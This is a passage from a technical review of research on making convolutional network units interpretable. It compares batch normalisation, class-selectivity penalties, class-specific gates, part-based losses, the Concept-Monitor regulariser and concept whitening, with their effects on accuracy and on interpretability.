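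ResNet and DenseNet also have shortcut connections, which carry activity past some layers. Training data affects the number of unique detectors too, since networks trained on Places had more of them than networks trained on ImageNet. Morcos and colleagues raised a related objection to an earlier comparison from Zhou's group, in which networks with more concept detectors tended to perform better. They noted that more units and greater depth could explain that pattern.

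The ranking therefore shows that a network with batch normalisation can have many concept detectors, but not that batch normalisation produced them. Without it, the same ResNet might have had more detectors, but might also have been hard to train, since batch normalisation is part of what made very deep networks practical. Batch normalisation could reduce the number of detectors in a network of fixed depth and still lead to more detectors overall by allowing researchers to train deeper networks.

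A controlled comparison would involve training one modern architecture with and without batch normalisation, keeping the width, depth, data and other regularisers fixed. VGG is a good candidate because it can be trained either way. Researchers would need to train each version from several random starts and compare the networks both at similar accuracy and after the same number of training steps. Repeating this at two or three depths would show whether the AlexNet result holds in larger networks.

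Replacing batch normalisation with other methods would help to identify the cause. Huang and colleagues' method can whiten a layer in small groups of units. A group size of one is ordinary batch normalisation, and larger groups remove more of the correlations between units. If whitening makes units unreadable, the number of detectors should fall as the groups grow. But the ZCA version keeps the result close to the original axes, so a constant number of detectors would not rule out an effect of rotation.

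Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation, which are common in language models, offer another test. Layer normalisation takes the values of all units for a single input, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. RMS normalisation skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Neither standardises a unit over a batch, so neither forces each unit's average towards a set value or adds noise from other images.

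Bird shows that the methods also differ in how strongly they depend on a layer's axes. Without learned scales and shifts, RMS normalisation gives the same result whether a rotation comes before or after it. For example, the values (3, 4) and their rotated version (5, 0) have the same root mean square, so both are divided by the same number. The same property holds in layer normalisation for any rotation that leaves the direction (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, but in batch normalisation only for reordering the units and flipping their signs. If units are hard to interpret because the layer is free to rotate, RMS normalisation should harm interpretability at least as much as batch normalisation does. It should do less harm if the cause is batch noise or the centring of each unit.

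## Does tying units to classes help or hurt accuracy?

Batch normalisation made the units of CIFAR-10 classifiers less class-selective, but other methods train units to be more so. These methods need no extra annotation because a classifier already has class labels. Their effect on accuracy varies. One regulariser that encouraged class selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks it was tested on, while two other methods reportedly produced class-specific units with little or no loss of accuracy.

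### The dispute over ablation

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage (the rise in loss on test images) with each unit's class selectivity. A positive correlation would suggest that the networks relied more on selective units. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in a digit classifier, and it was −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10, where more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating others.

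Depth probably accounts for part of the −0.428 correlation between selectivity and ablation damage. Early layers had less selective units, and ablating those units did more damage. Pooling all the layers would therefore give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any one layer. In a layer-by-layer analysis, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. People mostly look for object detectors in later layers, so the result is weak evidence against their usefulness.

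Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed, but found that it predicts damage to particular classes fairly well. Ablating their bed unit lowered accuracy most on youth hostels and bedrooms, and ablating a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. They also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on one chosen class. On average, removing five units this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

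Zhou's group then tried to predict which class each unit mattered to most. They trained a simple classifier on the conv5 units of three AlexNets, using each unit's selectivity for all 365 scene classes as input, and tested it on the units of two other AlexNets. It predicted the right class 38 per cent of the time. A version that used concept alignment instead of selectivity was right 39 per cent of the time.

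Recent work still accepts the findings of both groups. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) names them among its closest predecessors but addresses a different question, whether the largest individual weights are the ones that matter. Zhou's group had found that the total size of a unit's weights predicted damage both to overall accuracy and to single classes.

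Ablation cannot show whether selectivity is good for a network, however. A network that has learned to rely on a bed unit will lose accuracy when the unit is removed, even if it could have learned to recognise bedrooms equally well without one. Ablation can also hide a unit's importance if other units duplicate it. To find out whether networks need selective units, researchers have to change how selective the units become during training.

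### A penalty that turns selectivity up or down

That is what Leavitt and Morcos did in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added the class selectivity index to the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy − αS

S = (1/L) Σ (mean selectivity index of the units in layer l), summed over layers l = 1 to L

Because of the minus sign, a positive α encourages selectivity and a negative α discourages it. In the earlier penalty notation, R = S and λ = −α.

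S averages over the units in each layer before averaging over layers. In a network with one layer of 64 units and one of 512, a plain average over all units would give the wider layer eight-ninths of the influence, whereas S gives each layer half. S excludes the output layer because its units have to be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

During training, the penalty uses the class averages in the current batch. For Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, each batch had 4,096 images, or about 20 per class. Averages over so few images are noisy, but the researchers measured the final selectivity on the whole test set.

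They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10. For every value of α they trained 20 networks from different random starts, so chance differences between runs are much less of a concern here than in the AlexNet comparisons. All three architectures use batch normalisation, so even the networks with α = 0 have a regulariser known to lower selectivity.

### What happened to accuracy

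| Network | Selectivity at α = 0 | With less selectivity | With more selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 2 points gained at 0.22; no clear change at 0.12 | Accuracy down to about 25% at α = 5 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No loss at about 0.09; about 2 points lost near 0.01 | 5 points lost at α = 0.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5 points lost at about 0.07; about 1 point at 0.03 | Significant loss at α = 0.1 |

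Penalising class selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy from 51.6 per cent without the penalty to 53.6 per cent at α = −1, and every setting between −0.1 and −2.5 gave a significant gain. Stronger penalties erased the gain, and beyond α = −3.5, where mean selectivity was about 0.10, accuracy fell increasingly far below that of the ordinary network. ResNet20 and VGG16 did not become more accurate, but they could lose most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy.

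Rewarding selectivity lowered the accuracy of all three networks, and the drop was already significant at α = 0.1, the smallest positive value tested. ResNet18 was about 6 percentage points less accurate at α = 2 than at α = −2. At α = 5, its accuracy was about 25 per cent, roughly half that of the ordinary network.

These losses might have come from side effects of the penalty rather than selectivity itself, since a positive α left many units dead in ResNet20. The researchers repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, so that a unit can always recover. No units died, but accuracy still collapsed.

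At α = 0.7, most units in ResNet20 were still active on over 80 per cent of images, which suggests that the penalty did not raise selectivity by producing nearly dead units. This check is a little lenient, because it counts a feature map as active if its average is above zero, and a single active location is enough for that.

Precision, another measure of selectivity, gave similar results for moderate penalties. It is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. With 1,000 top images on CIFAR-10, a unit that responds to ten cats and nothing else has a selectivity of 1 but a precision of only about 0.11. The two measures diverged in ResNet20 at large positive α, perhaps because some units had come to respond to only a few images of one class.

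The penalty's effect also depended on the layer. Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and made little difference to ResNet20's. Reducing it in only the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point, over a narrow range of α, and lowered ResNet20's. So class selectivity seems more useful, or at least less harmful, near the output. But rewarding it in only the last three layers immediately lowered accuracy in both networks.

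A likely reason for the early-layer result is that classes share features. Edges and simple textures occur in almost every class, so a network that reserves an edge detector for one class must either classify the others without it or use more units for copies. ResNet18's first layers have 64 units each for 200 classes, so if each unit served only one class, most classes would have none. Later layers have more units and more distinctive features, so sharing explains their accuracy losses less well.

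### Did selectivity move into combinations of units?

A network could satisfy a penalty on single units by rotating the layer, which would hide selectivity instead of removing it. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports two tests of this possibility.

One test used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the units in another. The distance between two layers is 0 if one is a rotated copy of the other. Networks also differ because of their random starts, so for each α the researchers measured the distances between all 190 pairs of the 20 networks trained at that value as a baseline. They compared these with the 400 distances between a penalised network and an ordinary one.

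If the penalty only rotated the layers, the two sets of distances should be similar. The distances to ordinary networks were significantly larger for every negative α in ResNet20, and for all but −0.1 in ResNet18. The penalty therefore seems to have changed what the layers represent. Comparing these with distances among the ordinary networks would tighten the argument, since those networks might vary more among themselves.

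The other test measured how much selectivity a rotation could recover. For each layer, the researchers used validation images to search for the rotation that made the new axes as class-selective as possible, then measured the selectivity of those axes on test images. The recoverable selectivity fell as the penalty grew stronger, which would not have happened if selectivity had merely moved to other directions.

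In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity stayed about the same at every penalty strength. This is not surprising, because the classification layer needs information that separates the classes. But if the units in those layers became less selective while the best rotation stayed as selective as before, part of the selectivity moved into combinations of units.

### Selectivity and robustness

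The same penalty had mixed effects on images that differ from the training set. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested the two ResNets on images with ordinary kinds of damage. Less selective networks had up to 4 per cent higher average accuracy on the damaged version of Tiny ImageNet. Their higher starting accuracy explains only part of this gain, because they also kept a larger share of their normal accuracy for 12 of 15 kinds of damage on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of 19 on CIFAR-10.

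The result was the opposite for adversarial images, which the researchers altered in the directions that most increased the network's loss. The less selective networks made more mistakes on these images. Small input changes also changed the output of these networks more, which would explain their vulnerability.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest a reason why adversarial changes and ordinary damage to images have different effects. For each layer, they counted the directions needed to account for 90 per cent of the variance in the change that altered images caused. Both kinds of image produced changes spread over more directions in the less selective networks, but in the early layers the spread was much larger for adversarial images. An adversary can choose changes that matter to the classification, while ordinary damage affects the directions more or less indiscriminately. For someone choosing α,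 a less selective network may do better on new and blurred photographs but be easier to attack.

### Gates that assign units to classes

The method in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) learns a table of gates with one row per class and one column per unit (or "filter") in the last convolutional layer. Each gate is between 0 and 1, and each unit must have a gate of 1 for at least one class.

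In some rounds of training, the method multiplies the units' activity by the row for the image's correct class before classifying the image. Suppose two units have activities of 4 and 3 on a picture of a dog, and their gates for dogs are 1 and 0. The classifier then receives 4 and 0, and has to recognise the dog from the first unit alone. In the other rounds it receives both values as usual. The full loss is

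loss = cross-entropy + λ₁ × (cross-entropy with gates) + λ₂ × (penalty on the sum of the gates)

The last term applies only when the gates add up to more than a chosen limit, and it keeps each unit from being used for every class. The gates depend on the correct label, which is unknown for new images, so the network runs without them at test time. Training both with and without the gates should still affect what the units learn. A unit that is closed for dogs contributes nothing in the gated rounds, so the network learns to recognise dogs using the units that stay open.

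| Dataset | Classes | Units in the gated layer | Standard accuracy | Accuracy after gated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| Six animals from PASCAL VOC | 6 | 2,048 | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 69.8% | 67.8% |

Liang and colleagues report class-specific units without a sacrifice in accuracy. That is fair for the two small datasets, although neither gain in accuracy is convincing. The gain on CIFAR-10 was 23 test images out of 10,000, about the size of the sampling error. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs, it was 12 images out of 1,700, and the researchers also kept different layers fixed in the two networks. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, far more than sampling error would explain.

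The number of units may explain the loss of accuracy on ImageNet. The small datasets have several units for every class, but ImageNet has only 512 units for 1,000 classes. Its final gates averaged 0.0016, which amounts to about 0.8 of a unit per class. In the gated rounds, the network therefore had to recognise many classes from a small part of the layer. Training with a wider layer would test this inference.

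The units did become more closely tied to classes. Liang's group measured the mutual information between each unit's activity and membership of the class it matched best. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.112 to 0.160. A unit that identified one class perfectly would score 0.325. When they removed the units assigned to aeroplanes, the gated network could no longer recognise aeroplanes, but an ordinary network still could after losing the 10% of its units most active for that class.

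Individual units also located animals better. For cats, the average IoU between a unit's active region and the box around the animal rose from 0.38 to 0.47. This is a useful check because the gates get no information about where the animal is, but it still scores units against whole classes. If a class has six units to itself, they might detect six different parts or be near-copies of one another. The study did not count how many distinct concepts the layer covered.

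### A loss that ties each unit to one part of one class

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, had the more demanding goal of making each unit in the top convolutional layers respond only to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. The method needs no labels for parts. It assigns each unit to the class whose images activate it most and updates that assignment during training.

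The loss compares a unit's feature map with a set of templates. For a map of n × n locations there are n² positive templates, each with a peak at a different location, and one negative template for images of other classes. A positive template has the value

τ × max(1 − βd/n, −1)

at distance d from its peak, where d counts steps across and down the grid, and τ and β are constants. With β = 4, as in the experiments, and an 8 × 8 map, the values are τ at the peak, 0.5τ one step away, 0 at two steps and −τ at four or more. The negative template is −τ everywhere.

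The fit between a unit's map and a template depends on the sum, over all locations, of activity times template value. Suppose a unit has an activity of 2 at one location and 0 elsewhere. Its fit to the template centred there is 2τ. If it also has an activity of 2 at a location four steps away, where the template value is −τ, the sum falls to 2τ − 2τ = 0. On an image of another class, any activity worsens the fit to the negative template, so the fit is best when the unit is inactive everywhere.

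The penalty for each unit is minus the mutual information between its maps and the templates. It is lowest when a map shows both whether the image belongs to the unit's class and where the part is. The researchers show that, apart from a constant, the penalty is the sum of two entropies, one over classes and one over locations. A unit that responds to both the head and the legs of a cat has a high location entropy even though it serves only one class.

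The method also adds a convolutional layer to the network and a mask after each penalised layer. The mask is the positive template that fits the strongest response. On an 8 × 8 map, it keeps the peak, halves the four neighbouring values and removes everything else. Unlike the gates, the mask stays in place at test time. An accuracy difference from an ordinary network would therefore reflect the mask and the extra layer as well as the penalty.

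Zhang and colleagues applied this method to AlexNet and three versions of VGG, fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained networks on 37 animal categories. They left out ResNets because shortcut connections mix the patterns of different units in one feature map. They report that their units represented object parts much more clearly than ordinary units, judged by how well a unit matched a part and how steady its location was. They expected the method to "decrease the discrimination power a bit" and aimed to keep the loss small, so their claim is closer to a trade-off than to a gain in both accuracy and interpretability.

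The mask also complicates the interpretability result. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the longer version of the work, evaluates each unit after the mask is applied. A mask that removes all but one small region will make almost any unit look more localised. Applying the same mask to an ordinary network and scoring both would isolate the effect of the penalty. One strength of the approach, which the longer version points out, is that the penalty is meant to make most of a unit's activity meaningful, whereas Network Dissection examines only the top 0.5 per cent.

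### Why did the selectivity penalty cost more?

The gates and the part-based loss act only near the output, while the main selectivity penalty acts on every layer except the last. This difference probably matters, since classes share early features the most. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers also lowered accuracy immediately. The gates act on a single layer, so rewarding selectivity in the last layer alone would be a closer comparison.

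Liang's gates also let several classes share a unit. Sharing barely lowers the selectivity index when there are many classes, so the gates may be only slightly more permissive than a penalty whose target is a selectivity of 1. In Tiny ImageNet, a unit equally active for ten of the 200 classes and inactive for the rest has a selectivity of 0.91, far above the ordinary average of 0.35. Sharing lowers the index more on CIFAR-10, where a unit equally active for only three of the ten classes scores 0.64.

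How a regulariser ties units to classes seems more important. The selectivity penalty favours any change that widens the gap between a unit's top class and the rest, whether or not the change helps the network classify. The gates work through a second classification loss, so they favour class-specific units only as far as those units let the network recognise the class. In the rounds without gates, which made up two-thirds of the rounds on CIFAR-10, training can use every unit for every class.

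The gated networks may also have become more selective by a smaller amount. Liang's group did not report the selectivity index, and *Selectivity considered harmful* did not report their mutual information score, so nobody can compare the two increases from the published figures. A mild increase in selectivity might lower accuracy by a fraction of a point, which 20 training runs can detect but a single comparison on CIFAR-10 cannot. Once the ImageNet loss is included, the results conflict less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both are consistent with class-specific units reducing accuracy only slightly when there are few classes and many units in a late layer, and substantially otherwise.

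### Clear units that serve many classes

A unit can be interpretable without being class-selective, so interpretability might not lower accuracy even if class selectivity always did. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that responds to wheels in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The three classes whose accuracy falls most when the unit is ablated all have wheels as an important part. A person can name what the unit detects in one word, even though it isn't specific to one class.

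How selective such a unit is depends on how many classes share the concept. If a unit is equally active for its top class and for a fraction q of the other classes, and silent for the rest, then

selectivity = (1 − q)/(1 + q)

A unit can detect one concept clearly and still have low selectivity if many classes share that concept. For example, if half the other classes contain sky, as they might in a collection of outdoor scenes, a perfect sky detector scores 0.33, slightly below the average for an ordinary ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. Wheels are a weaker example, because a perfect wheel detector scores 0.90 if 5 per cent of the other ImageNet classes have wheels. Weak activity on images without the concept would lower both scores.

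Rewarding class selectivity discourages such shared concepts, which also need fewer units. If 20 parts each occur in five classes, a layer can cover them with 20 shared units, but it needs 100 if each unit can serve only one class. The loss of accuracy under a positive α could come partly from breaking up good shared detectors, which would not make the network any easier to interpret.

The part-based loss has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues assume that two categories do not share parts, arguing that the eyes of dogs and cats appear in different surroundings. That is reasonable for animals' faces, but the loss would train a wheel unit assigned to cars not to activate on trucks. The gates can leave a wheel unit open for both classes.

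When the penalty lowered ResNet18's selectivity and raised its accuracy, its units may have come to represent either clear concepts that many classes share or mixtures of unrelated ones. Selectivity and precision are both based on classes, so neither can distinguish these cases. Running Network Dissection on the networks trained at α = −1, 0 and 1 could distinguish them. If the number of unique detectors fell at α = −1, the gain in accuracy came with a loss of interpretable units. If it rose, penalising class selectivity would be a candidate for the regulariser that Zhou's group asked for, since the gain in accuracy already holds over 20 runs.

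## Can a penalty tie units to named concepts without losing accuracy?

A list of named concepts can distinguish a clear wheel detector from a unit that responds to several unrelated things, whereas class labels cannot. The concept diversity regulariser, a penalty built on such a list that Khan, Oikarinen and Weng introduced in *Concept-Monitor*, comes closer than any other method so far to what Zhou and colleagues asked for in 2018. It improved both accuracy and interpretability in an 18-layer ResNet, but in a 50-layer one accuracy barely changed and the number of interpretable units fell by a third.

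### Placing units among words

The penalty starts from CLIP-Dissect's similarity scores between words and units. It also uses CLIP's text embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for the words, which tend to be similar for words with related meanings. The method gives each unit a position among the words by taking a weighted average of their embeddings:

u = Σ wᵢ f(i)  wᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sₖ/T)

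Here f(i) is the embedding of word i, sᵢ is the similarity between that word and the unit, and the second sum runs over every word k on the list. The weights wᵢ add up to 1. The temperature T controls how much of the weight goes to the words most similar to the unit. At T = 0.01, the value used in the paper, a word whose similarity is 0.02 higher than another's gets about seven times the weight. At T = 0.5 the weights are almost equal, so all units get nearly the same position.

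The researchers then choose anchors, which are the words they want the layer to cover. In most of their experiments the anchors were the labels in Broden, the dataset behind Network Dissection. For each anchor, the method finds the nearest unit and measures how far away it is. The average of these gaps is the anchor distance:

anchor distance = (1/A) Σ minⱼ |uⱼ − f(a)|

where the sum runs over all A anchors and j runs over the units. The training loss is cross-entropy plus β times the anchor distance, with β = 1 as the penalty weight.

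To see what this rewards, suppose the list has two words, both anchors, with the embeddings dog = (1, 0) and sky = (0, 1). The layer has three units, and T is 0.01.

| Unit | Similarity to dog | Similarity to sky | Position | Distance to dog | Distance to sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.20 | (0.88, 0.12) | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.20 | (0.73, 0.27) | 0.38 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

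Unit A is nearest to dog and unit C is nearest to sky, so the anchor distance is (0.17 + 0.71)/2 = 0.44. If training raises C's similarity to sky from 0.20 to 0.22, C moves to (0.12, 0.88) and the anchor distance falls to 0.17. Unit B is nearest to neither anchor, so small changes to B don't affect the penalty.

The penalty uses CLIP-Dissect instead of Network Dissection because training needs a gradient. Network Dissection's IoU depends on counts of pixels above a threshold. A tiny change to a weight usually moves no pixel across the threshold, so the IoU stays the same and its gradient is zero; when a pixel does cross, the IoU jumps. CLIP-Dissect's cos cubed similarity changes smoothly with a unit's activity, so its gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to bring a unit closer to an anchor.

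The idea came from comparing a well-trained network with a badly trained one. The badly trained network, whose learning rate was too high, reached only 3 per cent accuracy and had an anchor distance of 0.47, compared with 0.38 for the well-trained network. This is a reason to try the penalty, but it does not show that more diverse concepts make a good network more accurate, because a network that has learned almost nothing will lack diverse concepts anyway.

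### The results for two networks

*Concept-Monitor* reports networks trained on a subset of Places365, with and without the penalty:

| Network | Accuracy | Interpretable units | Anchor distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 47.48 ± 0.13% | 106 ± 4 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 with penalty | 48.33 ± 0.08% | 148 ± 7 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.12 ± 0.44% | 544 ± 41 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 with penalty | 49.32 ± 0.02% | 361 ± 16 | 0.27 |

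In ResNet-18, accuracy rose by 0.85 points and the number of interpretable units rose by 39 per cent. Both changes are several times larger than the spread between runs, but the paper does not report the number of runs.

In ResNet-50, the accuracy gain of 0.20 points is smaller than the baseline's spread, so it could be chance. The number of interpretable units fell by 183, which is more than four times the baseline's spread and probably not due to chance. The paper's text emphasises the ResNet-18 result and, for ResNet-50, mentions only the improvements in accuracy and concept diversity, not the fall in interpretable units. Khan's 2023 master's thesis, also called *Concept-Monitor*, contains the same table and doesn't explain the fall either. There seems to be no independent replication.

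The accuracy gain in ResNet-18 may also depend on the small training set. To save time, the researchers used 1,000 images for each of the 365 classes. Chen and colleagues report 54.5 per cent accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, seven points above the baseline here. Overfitting is usually worse with less data, so any regulariser has more room to improve accuracy.

The penalty also gives the network information that the baseline doesn't get. It compares each unit's activity with CLIP's scores for the same photographs, so part of the accuracy gain could come from CLIP's extra supervision, with clearer units as a by-product. Training on the full dataset would test the first concern. To test the second, researchers could keep CLIP's scores but replace the anchor embeddings with random ones. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not come from covering the named concepts.

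The interpretability result has a circularity problem, because CLIP supplied the judgements both in training and in counting interpretable units, and the Broden words appear to have served as the vocabulary both times. The researchers argue that the increase is not due to overfitting, since they trained on Places images and counted units on Broden images, but this only rules out overfitting to particular images. A count from Network Dissection would be more convincing, and the researchers already used that method elsewhere in the paper to follow ordinary training. There the two methods gave conflicting results for one of the three units tracked, which CLIP-Dissect matched to a texture and Network Dissection labelled "amphitheatre".

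Circularity cannot be the whole story, though. If training on CLIP's judgements simply inflated the count, ResNet-50 should have gained interpretable units too.

The penalty acted on only one layer, the last group of convolutions before the classifier, and the table gives unit counts only for that layer. The results do not show whether units in earlier layers became more or less clear, or what happens at other values of β.

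### Why might ResNet-50 have lost interpretable units?

The anchor distance improved in ResNet-50 while the count got worse, so the penalty evidently rewards something other than what the count measures. The formulas suggest that this happens because a unit's position depends only on the differences between its similarities, whereas the count uses a fixed threshold. For example, similarities of 0.22 to dog and 0.20 to sky put a unit in the same place as similarities of 0.03 and 0.01, but only the first unit would pass a threshold of 0.1. Training can therefore bring units closer to the anchors while lowering their similarity to every word.

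The lost units may also have been duplicates. The penalty does not reward a second dog unit, so training could pull one of the two towards an uncovered anchor. If that unit did not come to match the new word well, the count would fall by one but the layer would cover the concepts more evenly, a much smaller loss than the table suggests. Counting unique detectors would show whether the lost units were duplicates, and would need no new training if the researchers kept the networks.

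The penalty also cannot act on every unit at once if the layer is wide enough. If all 1,197 Broden labels were anchors during training, at most 1,197 units could be the nearest to an anchor at any step. ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in this layer, so at least 851 of them would go unpenalised at each step.

ResNet-18 has the opposite problem, with 512 units for 1,197 anchors, so many anchors must share a unit. In the example above, a single unit shared by dog and sky would have a total distance of 1.41 whether it responded to dogs alone, sky alone or any mixture of the two. With three equally spaced anchors, a pure unit has a total distance of 2.83 and an equal mixture has 2.45, so the penalty favours the mixture. The anchors that share a unit will often be related, such as "chair" and "armchair", and a mixture of those is still easy to name. The count did rise in ResNet-18, but the formula doesn't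 prevent unrelated concepts from sharing a unit.

These explanations are inferences from the mathematics. If the first is right, a simple fix would be to add a term that rewards a high maximum similarity for each unit. A shorter list of anchors would reduce the crowding in ResNet-18.

### Concept whitening

Concept whitening ties chosen units to chosen concepts by changing the layer itself. Chen and colleagues take a trained network, replace one batch normalisation layer and train for one more epoch. For a layer's values x, the new layer computes

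output = Qᵀ Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

The part after Qᵀ is the same whitening as in decorrelated batch normalisation. The rotation Qᵀ is new, and turns the axes so that axis 1 points towards the first concept, axis 2 towards the second, and so on.

The method finds the rotation using a separate set of example images for each concept, so the scene photographs need no concept labels. Chen and colleagues cropped these examples from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 types of object marked. The method chooses Q to maximise the average value of each concept's examples on that concept's axis, summed over all the concepts. A feature map has many values, so the method first reduces it to one number by averaging the highest values from each small patch.

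The network trains on scenes as usual while Q stays fixed. Every 20 batches, the method updates Q on the concept images while all the other weights stay fixed. The concept images therefore affect the other weights only indirectly, as those weights adapt to the new axes in the batches that follow. The weights need to adapt because the rotation usually comes before the ReLU.

The paper reports accuracy on Places365:

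| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The accuracy figure for each whitened network is an average over five runs, with three randomly chosen concepts per run, and over several positions of the whitened layer. Accuracy fell by up to 0.6 points in two networks and rose by 0.2 in two others. Chen and colleagues claim only that whitening does not hurt performance, which the table roughly supports. The table is not evidence that whitening improves accuracy, especially as the original networks apparently did not get the extra epoch of training.

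Three named concepts are also very few for a layer that can have 512 units. Chen and colleagues report that accuracy changed little with other numbers of concepts, but their main interpretability tests used seven at a time and covered only the named axes. The method also whitens the other axes, and counting concept detectors across the whole layer would show whether those axes became harder to interpret.

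### Do the whitened axes match their concepts?

The evidence that the axes match their named concepts is fairly good in late layers. After whitening layer 16 of ResNet-18, the researchers displayed the ten images with the highest values on each of three axes, and all of them showed the right concept. In layer 2, the axes captured simpler features associated with the concepts. Images of white or grey objects on blue backgrounds had high values on the aeroplane axis, and images with warm colours had high values on the bed axis.

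They also measured how well each axis separated its concept from the other 79, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 14 concepts, the whitened axes generally had higher AUCs than single units in an ordinary network, even though the researchers picked the ordinary network's best unit for each concept.

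High activity on an axis does not show that the classifier uses it, so the researchers also shuffled one axis's values among the images and measured how much the loss grew. Shuffling the aeroplane axis raised the loss for airfields far more than shuffling unrelated axes did, and had almost no effect on the loss for bedrooms.

In one comparison, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary batch normalisation and a penalty, an extra loss that trained seven of its units to classify seven concepts. They computed how similar the layer's activity was for images of different concepts, relative to images of the same concept. The average ratio was 0.94 in a standard network, 0.85 with the penalty and 0.35 with whitening, so the penalty barely separated the concepts. However, the ratio covers every unit in the layer, and whitening spreads activity evenly over all directions, which probably lowers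 the ratio whether or not the named axes are any clearer.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, since concepts such as aeroplanes and sky occur together. It is possible to work out how much this costs. If two concepts have a correlation of ρ, two uncorrelated axes that share the burden equally can each have a correlation with their own concept of at most

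(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ)) / 2

For ρ = 0.6 this is 0.95, so the loss is small. For ρ = 0.9, as with the beds and pillows, it is 0.85. The researchers suggest letting related concepts share a block of correlated units.

*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) found that ordinary concept whitening can fail to separate similar concepts. On 9,173 images of fruit and weeds, it hardly separated Melrose apples from Fuji apples, and at the fourth layer the five images with the highest values on the Melrose axis were all weeds. The paper's version arranges the concepts in a tree and keeps related ones closer together than unrelated ones. With ResNet-50 it reached 69.5 per cent accuracy, against 69.3 for ordinary concept whitening, a difference well within the variation over five runs. The results table doesn't include a network with batch normalisation,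 so it doesn't show how whitening itself affects accuracy.

A more basic criticism is that a whitened unit can carry information about concepts other than its own. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether handwritten digits from 1 to 6 were below 4. They aligned one unit with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2". In most runs only one of the two units matched its concept well, so they examined a run in which both had an AUC above 0.9. That run passed all the checks Chen and colleagues had used. But a second network trained on any single unit's feature map could recognise a 1, a 2 or a 3 with over 95 per cent accuracy.

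They give two reasons. First, uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x² has no correlation with x but is completely determined by it. Second, the AUC uses one number per feature map, but a map contains much more information. For example, a map that roughly preserves the shape of a handwritten digit will reveal which digit it is, whatever the unit's average value.

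The second reason matters less in this network than Mahinpei and colleagues suggest. The network's remaining layers reduce each map to a single average before classifying, so they could not use most of the information the second network extracted. The second reason matters more in a deeper network, where the next layer receives the whole map. Mahinpei and colleagues also do not report the same test on a batch-normalised network, so it is unclear whether whitening made the problem better or worse.

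Their other observation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the final layer gave the units aligned with "is a 1" and "is a 2" weights of 0.874 and 0.056, even though the two concepts matter equally to the task. Anyone reading those weights would conclude that the network relied on the first concept and barely used the second.

### Adding a layer of named concepts instead

Unlike both methods, concept bottleneck models add a layer in which every unit represents a named concept from the start. The first part of the model predicts the concepts from the image, and the second part predicts the class from the concept values alone. For a bird, the first part might predict "yellow belly" and "pointed beak", and the second would predict the species.

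Such a model can be useful, but it does not answer the 2018 question. The named layer is interpretable because people labelled its concepts for training, but the units below it can be as hard to interpret as before. Everything the classifier uses must also pass through the listed concepts, whereas the concept diversity regulariser and concept whitening leave the rest of the layer free to represent other information.

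Two recent methods likewise leave the original units unchanged. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) freeze a trained network and attach a new part that represents each concept as a list of numbers. They point out that a concept can be active without influencing the output. For example, a bird classifier could report "red plumage" for every cardinal while relying on the crest. Their training therefore penalises absent concepts that affect the output and requires present concepts to be enough to produce it. One could in principle add a similar term to a penalty on hidden units.

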